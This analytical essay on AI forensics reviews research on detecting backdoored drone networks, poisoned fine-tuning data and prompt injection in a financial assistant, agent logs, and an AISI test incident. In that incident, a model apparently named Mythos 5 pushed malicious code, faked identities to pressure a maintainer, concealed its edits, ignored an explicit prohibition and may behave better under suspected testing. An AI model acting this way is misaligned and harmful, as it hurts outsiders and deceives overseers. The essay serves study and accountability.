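Suppose a camera drone drops onto a football player. The owner calls it an accident, but the police suspect that someone trained the drone to find that player. Schneider and Breitinger (2023) studied this kind of case in *Towards AI forensics*. In their scenario, the investigator can show pictures to the drone and read values from its memory, but doesn't have the source code or the training data.

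A harmless drone in this scenario follows the referee, while a malicious one also looks for a shirt number, say 10. The investigator runs footage similar to what the drone filmed through its network, then sorts the network's internal values into 500 groups whose members respond alike. For each group, she looks at the six pictures that produced the strongest response. If all six show the number 10, the network has probably learned to detect it. A few per cent of the groups in the higher layers of the malicious networks behaved this way, but none did in the harmless networks.

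The task became harder when the harmless drone also had to read shirt numbers, because its network then contained some suspicious groups too, though fewer. The investigator therefore needs a harmless model for comparison and may have to train one herself.

In the second case, a parcel drone should release its load over a landing pad, but an attacker has trained it to release the load over a particular person as well. Schneider and Breitinger tested this case using everyday photographs as stand-ins. The tampered networks misclassified 42% of the legitimate images for that action, compared with 40% for untampered networks, a difference that an ordinary performance test would hardly show. Their method could expose the tampering, but only if the investigator already had pictures resembling the attacker's target.

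They also tested whether they could tell which category of images a network had not learned, and were right between 70% and 100% of the time, depending on the network and the images. In a related test, they checked whether the investigator's pictures covered every category the network had learned. For one network, changing one threshold cut the accuracy of this check from 92% to 13%. A defence lawyer would want to know who chose the threshold and whether they chose it before seeing the result.

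Even a perfect version of the method would show only what the drone had learned to recognise. A broadcaster might train a drone to find number 10 because she is the star of the team. The decision to drop on her would be made in the control software, which Schneider and Breitinger left out of their study. Establishing the purpose behind that decision would require evidence about a person.

Schneider and Breitinger contrast their work with the 2019 paper, which they say concerns AI built with "good intentions". That description fits the paper's definition, which covers only failures and so excludes a drone that hits the person its maker chose, because the drone worked as designed. But it is wrong about the rest of the paper, where Baggili and Behzadan name "intentionally malicious models" and ask investigators to determine intent.

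### Models that nobody can explain

Unexplainability is the first of the three obstacles in the 2019 paper. Baggili and Behzadan thought that finding the root cause of a failure might require an accurate account of how the model reached its decision, and researchers were far from being able to give one. They also cited the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's argument that explanation may become harder, or even impossible, as AI advances.

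As a remedy, they suggested describing the model at a higher level. Their example was *A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI* (Behzadan, Munir and Yampolskiy, 2018), which proposed modelling harmful AI behaviour as psychological disorders. The paper argued that AI was becoming too complex for formal analysis of what a system can do and how to control it, and that researchers could instead borrow methods of diagnosis and treatment from the study of mental illness. For example, a reinforcement learning system that neglects its task to collect an easy reward might count as addicted.

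Courts hear psychiatric evidence about people, so a description at this level isn't worthless in law. A diagnosis might help predict what the system will do next. But psychiatrists work from agreed criteria and long experience with patients, while Behzadan and colleagues offered general directions for research. And calling a system addicted wouldn't tell a court whether a careless designer or an attacker had made it so. (AI Psychiatry, despite its name, makes no diagnoses of this kind.)

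Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, have also had to accept partial explanations, and their methods fit forensic work imperfectly. Schneider and Breitinger pointed out in 2023 that explanation techniques assume either full access to a model or access to its outputs alone, while an investigator often has something in between. She may also have only inputs similar to the one that caused the harm. An explanation produced under these conditions could give her a lead, but it would be hard to present as proof.

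Many investigations don't need a full explanation, however. Alice can show that the car's network misreads a sign with the trigger and reads the same sign correctly without it, even if she doesn't know how the network recognises signs. A second examiner can repeat the comparison. This approach requires access to the model and a good guess about which input caused the error. Without them, unexplainability is as serious a problem as Baggili and Behzadan feared.

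### Anti-forensics

The second obstacle in the 2019 paper is anti-forensics, deliberate steps to destroy, hide or falsify evidence. Criminals already use it on ordinary computers, and Baggili and Behzadan expected them to use it against AI investigations too. Baggili had co-written a classification of these techniques in 2016, but it did not include AI.

The recovery tools work only if a suspect's interference is limited. AI Psychiatry and Zen both need a common framework and a complete, untampered memory image. Their developers argue that superficial disguises, such as renaming layers, would achieve little because the software must still pass the same basic information to the graphics processor. They assume that an opponent cannot rewrite the framework or the software beneath it. They also acknowledge that hardware that isolates or encrypts memory can prevent the examiner from getting a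 usable image.

Hardware-protected memory is probably the most common obstacle, and often an unintended one. Companies use it to guard trade secrets and personal data, but it can block an investigator as effectively as a criminal's precautions would.

The claim about superficial disguises is plausible, but it rests on reasoning about how the software works. Neither evaluation measured how often the tool still found a model that someone had tried to hide. The tools also can't show whether somebody staged the contents of the memory before the examiner arrived. To rule that out, the examiner would need records from outside the machine, such as a hash of the original model or logs on a server that the suspect could not reach.

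## From findings to responsibility

An examiner who recovers the right model and finds its fault has answered only part of what Baggili and Behzadan wanted to know. She may be able to say that tampered training data made a car misread a sign, but a court deciding who pays also needs to know who owed the victim a duty of care and whether they met it.

Most accidents have several causes, and the law determines which of them make someone liable. In the Uber crash, the NTSB named the operator's distraction and the company's carelessness among the causes without assigning blame to either party. An examiner can sometimes test whether an extra safety check would have stopped a failure by adding the check and running the system again. But whether the company should have had the check depends on what it would have cost, what the company knew at the time and what the law requires. Under some rules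 on defective products, carelessness doesn't matter, so the same findings can make a company liable in one lawsuit and not in another.

### Three investigators and one financial assistant

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) argue in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* that what an investigator can establish depends first on what she can access. They would therefore organise the field by access rather than by source, as in the 2019 scheme, or by stage, as in FALC.

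In their worked example, a financial advisory firm uses an assistant built on another company's language model. The assistant can look up documents in a store, see clients' past interactions and carry out transactions that pass policy checks. Over several weeks it begins to steer clients toward a fraudulent product, and it eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. Someone may have poisoned the fine-tuning data (the examples used to adapt a trained model), corrupted a document in the store or hidden instructions in text the assistant read. The cause could also be a model update or a weakness in the transaction controls.

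| Access | What the investigator holds | Who holds it here | Conclusion | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Weights, training data and training records | Model provider | Poisoned fine-tuning examples led to the steering | High |
| Grey-box | Logs, prompts, stored documents, records of tool use | Advisory firm | The suspect document alone doesn't reproduce the behaviour, and the policy checks ran as configured | Medium |
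| Black-box | Inputs, outputs and timing | Regulator | The harmful behaviour is systematic, but the cause could lie in the model or in what it was reading | Low |

The ranking is sensible, but the confidence levels are labels for a hypothetical case, and nobody has measured them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun themselves warn that tracing a large model's behaviour to particular training examples is often approximate and hard for others to reproduce, which is difficult to reconcile with "high" confidence. Wider access lets an investigator run more tests, but she still needs to know how often each test is wrong.

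The provider is also a potential defendant. In the example, its finding implicates the provider itself, so the other parties can reasonably believe it. If it had blamed a document in the firm's store instead, the firm would have wanted to check the fine-tuning data but couldn't have. The party with the best access will often be the one with the most to lose, and the confidence levels don't account for this.

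If the policy checks ran exactly as configured, as the firm found, then their configuration allowed the unauthorised transaction. Poisoned data may explain why the assistant attempted the transaction, but the firm was presumably responsible for the controls that should have stopped it. A court could hold both companies liable, and better access to the model wouldn't settle how to divide the damages.

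### The order of volatility

Examiners of ordinary computers copy the most short-lived evidence first, a practice set out in an internet guideline called RFC 3227. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose an equivalent order for AI systems, from the evidence that disappears fastest to the evidence that lasts longest:

1. The temporary calculations in the AI chip's memory, which the next request may overwrite
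2. The context window, meaning the full text in front of the model when it answered, including hidden instructions and retrieved documents
3. Network traffic and tool commands in transit
4. The working memory of the host computer
5. Logs of requests and responses
6. The document store, which changes as people add and remove files
7. The agent's saved memory and records of its tool use
8. The model's weights and saved intermediate versions
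9. The training data and the records of how the developer used it

An investigator can usually get the first three only if somebody set up logging or network capture before the incident. The last two are stable and often reveal the most about poisoning, but the provider normally keeps them. A client who lost her savings probably has a few screenshots of the conversation, which show that the assistant recommended the product but not why.

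The order is based on reasoning rather than measurements of how fast each kind of evidence decays, and it will vary between companies. A firm that deletes its agent's records every week but never changes its document store should copy the records first. The entry on working memory is also too pessimistic. Dehghantanha and Homayoun write that tools for finding AI software in a memory image are not yet well supported, but Oygenblik and colleagues had already built two that work on Python programs.

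### Proving which version acted

In the example, the regulator saves transcripts and the version names the provider reported. It later learns that the provider has updated the model, so it can no longer test the version that steered the clients. An examiner with a seized disk doesn't have this problem, because her copy stays the same.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the missing safeguard "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between a piece of behaviour and the exact model, settings, retrieved material and serving conditions that produced it. They do not specify a mechanism. A provider might, for example, sign each response together with hashes of the model file and the settings. An investigator could then demand the file that matches the hash. But the signature would prove only what the provider had asserted, so the investigator would also want an independent check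 that the provider was really running that file.

Without attestation, the regulator's surrogate model would only approximate the updated model, which may differ from the one that caused the harm. Even a perfect copy of the updated model would provide no evidence of what the update changed. Baggili and Behzadan asked in 2019 for ways to quantify a surrogate's uncertainty, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun still list this as an open problem.

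### Is the 2019 scheme "model-centric"?

Dehghantanha and Homayoun credit Baggili and Behzadan with naming the field, but they call the 2019 scheme "model-centric". They say it has little on the serving software, document stores and agent records that dominate current incidents. However, their summary of the scheme mentions only model authentication, model identification and extraction, and model malware, which all fall in one of its four classes. Another class, application, already covers API usage and sign-in logs. Gruber and Hilgert, who studied the AI agent OpenClaw in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, place their work in the 2019 scheme under substrate and application.

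The charge is therefore wrong about the scheme's structure but fair about its detail. Baggili and Behzadan divided the model class into five parts and gave the application class much less attention. An investigator of the financial assistant would find no advice in their paper on freezing a document store or recovering the context window. A better criticism would be that their classes help her work out where evidence comes from but not whether she can get it. Sorting by access has the advantage of helping with the second problem, though Dehghantanha and Homayoun haven't yet tried their workflow on a collection of real investigations.

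### What the agent did and what its user wanted

An investigator can have every log of an agent's actions and still not know whom to blame. Gruber and Hilgert describe the central problem as separating what the agent did from what its user "requested, knew, or intended".

To learn which traces OpenClaw leaves, they installed it on a virtual machine, performed one action at a time and copied the disk after each. Comparing successive copies showed what each action had changed. The session transcripts were the richest source, partly because they also contain the model's written reasoning. Other files hold the agent's long-term notes, its permissions and its scheduled tasks.

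Suppose OpenClaw deletes a company's customer database. The transcript should show the command and what came before it. The user may have asked the agent to free up disk space, or scheduled a cleanup months earlier and forgotten it. A stranger may have sent the instruction through a connected chat account. (Gruber and Hilgert cite laboratory experiments in which OpenClaw obeyed people other than its owner.) A note the agent saved weeks before may also have influenced it. OpenClaw can hold risky commands until the user approves them. A surviving record of approval would be good evidence that the user permitted the deletion, but weaker evidence that she understood what she was approving.

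Replaying the request once isn't enough to show whether it caused the deletion, because the model can respond differently to identical inputs and leave different traces. If the agent deletes nothing the second time, the examiner hasn't shown that the request was harmless. She has to replay it many times and report how often the deletion occurs.

### The attack on an open-source project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran repeated replays of this kind after an incident in one of its own tests. Its *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise that it ran 122 times with several models in July 2026. The agents had to solve a challenge on a simulated network. To measure their full abilities, AISI gave them internet access and ran them without the developers' cyber safeguards.

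In ten of the runs, agents acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the runs within an hour.

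When someone publicly questioned the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Here the system under investigation falsified the evidence, whereas Baggili and Behzadan had expected criminals to do so. AISI could tell what the edits were for because it had the agent's transcripts, but the maintainer had only what was visible from outside.

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) examines a test that AISI designed, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a model that Anthropic built. Both came out on 23 October. The two teams shared their findings, and a few researchers on each side could read the unredacted transcripts. AISI also arranged to share them with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, for a separate review.

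Preparing for an outside review can reveal incidents that an internal search missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers other cases, in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. Anthropic had found three after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. While gathering material for METR's review, it discovered transcripts that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth.

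**The replay.** AISI's technical account is Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their old conversation with a summary, and the researchers used this as a restart point:

1. They took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, and corrected wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated.
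2. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.
3. They let the model carry on for up to 50 turns. A simulator supplied the responses, so nothing reached the internet. They did this 25 times at each of nine levels of added information.
4. Separately, they asked the model directly whether the attack was within the rules and whether it would harm a real person.

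With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer in most cases that the attack was harmful and out of bounds. When it was left to work without being asked, it continued in every run, even with all 16 additions. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing. They then added a section stating "DO NOT ATTACK", and Mythos 5 still continued in three of 25 runs. Five of the six other models in the main comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would do harm.

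Järviniemi and colleagues also collected 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In one, Mythos 5 treated timestamps from 2026 as a sign of a fake environment, although it was 2026. Every bad argument supported the conclusion that would let the model carry on, and Mythos 5 used more of them than any other model. The researchers take this as evidence of "motivated reasoning". The one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it looks, because the maintainer was real, so arguments that the maintainer was real were less likely to be bad. The gap between what Mythos 5 said and what it did is stronger evidence.

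In a broader test with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra and at most 8% for six other models. Newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected far more often that someone was testing their alignment. AISI couldn't tell whether they were better behaved or only more alert to tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on this point.

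A court would also question the use of Opus 5, another Claude model, to classify the results, because Opus 5 was one of the models under test. An expert who relied on those classifications would have to explain how often they are wrong.

### The five questions put to the inquiry

Järviniemi and colleagues don't cite the 2019 paper, but its five questions can be applied to their work. The transcripts show the sequence of events, but the location of the failure is only partly clear. AISI found faults in its own test and in the model's behaviour. It had what Dehghantanha and Homayoun call grey-box access, with no detailed information about how Anthropic trained Mythos 5. The researchers suspect that training rewarded reasoning that helped finish the task, whether or not it was true, but they call their evidence indirect.

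The question of what would have prevented the attack has the best answer. UK AISI acknowledged in August that it hadn't specifically told the agents to avoid social engineering. It had also misconfigured the task in some runs, so that the agent wrongly concluded that it couldn't succeed within the rules. In the replay, an explicit prohibition cut the number of runs that continued from 25 in 25 to three in 25. Järviniemi and colleagues stress those three, which are worrying, but the other 22 matter more for prevention because they suggest that a plain instruction would probably have stopped the attack. With only 25 runs, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. An instruction in the original prompt might also have worked better or worse than one in a summary.

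The question about malice fits this case badly. AISI attributes the attack to the agent's pursuit of its task, and there is no sign that a person ordered it. The remaining question is whether Mythos 5 took the maintainer for a real person, and AISI could not check the model's written reasoning or its answers against anything else. Even a firm answer would have no obvious place in laws of intent written for people.

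Both inquiries identify causes, but neither settles who is responsible. AISI accepts that its design choices enabled the behaviour to some degree. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and the company's own earlier ones to a failure of operational security and to two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. If the maintainer had accepted the code and its users had lost money, a court would have had to weigh AISI's open internet connection against Anthropic's training. It would also have wanted to see what the two had agreed about risk when they switched off the safeguards.

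### What regulators and insurers can demand

AISI had full transcripts because it was running an experiment. Elsewhere, somebody has to require the records before anything goes wrong. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point to five articles of the EU AI Act, which apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk:

- **Article 12** requires that the system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime, in enough detail to reconstruct how it functioned.
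- **Article 18** requires technical documentation.
- **Article 19** covers how long companies keep the automatic logs.
- **Article 26** requires an organisation that uses the system to inform the provider and the authorities when it identifies a serious incident.
- **Article 73** requires the provider to report serious incidents. If the organisation using the system can't reach the provider, this duty passes to that organisation.

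The Act's duties take effect in stages, on dates that vary by system, so an investigator has to check which duties applied to the system on the day of the incident before she concludes that a missing log broke the law. Dehghantanha and Homayoun have the advisory firm file a serious-incident report, but they don't say whether its assistant would count as high-risk. The logging rules would mostly help investigators with grey-box access. As Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe them, the rules don't require model version attestation or give the logs to the client who lost money.

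In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) advise insurers to encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim involving an AI agent. They also recommend approving panels of AI specialists in advance, so that a policyholder knows whom to call.

Trout and colleagues also suggest that insurers exclude losses caused by failures at the model provider, at least while such losses remain uninsurable. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a single defect could produce claims from a great many policyholders at once. With that exclusion, cover could depend on what the forensic report finds. The advisory firm might lose its cover if the provider's poisoned data caused the loss and keep it if the firm's own weak transaction checks did, so the firm would have a financial reason to blame itself and the insurer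 would have one to blame the provider. Neither could prove its case without the provider's training records, so an insurer that wants a useful forensic report should make sure before the policy starts that the firm's contract with the provider gives an investigator access to them.
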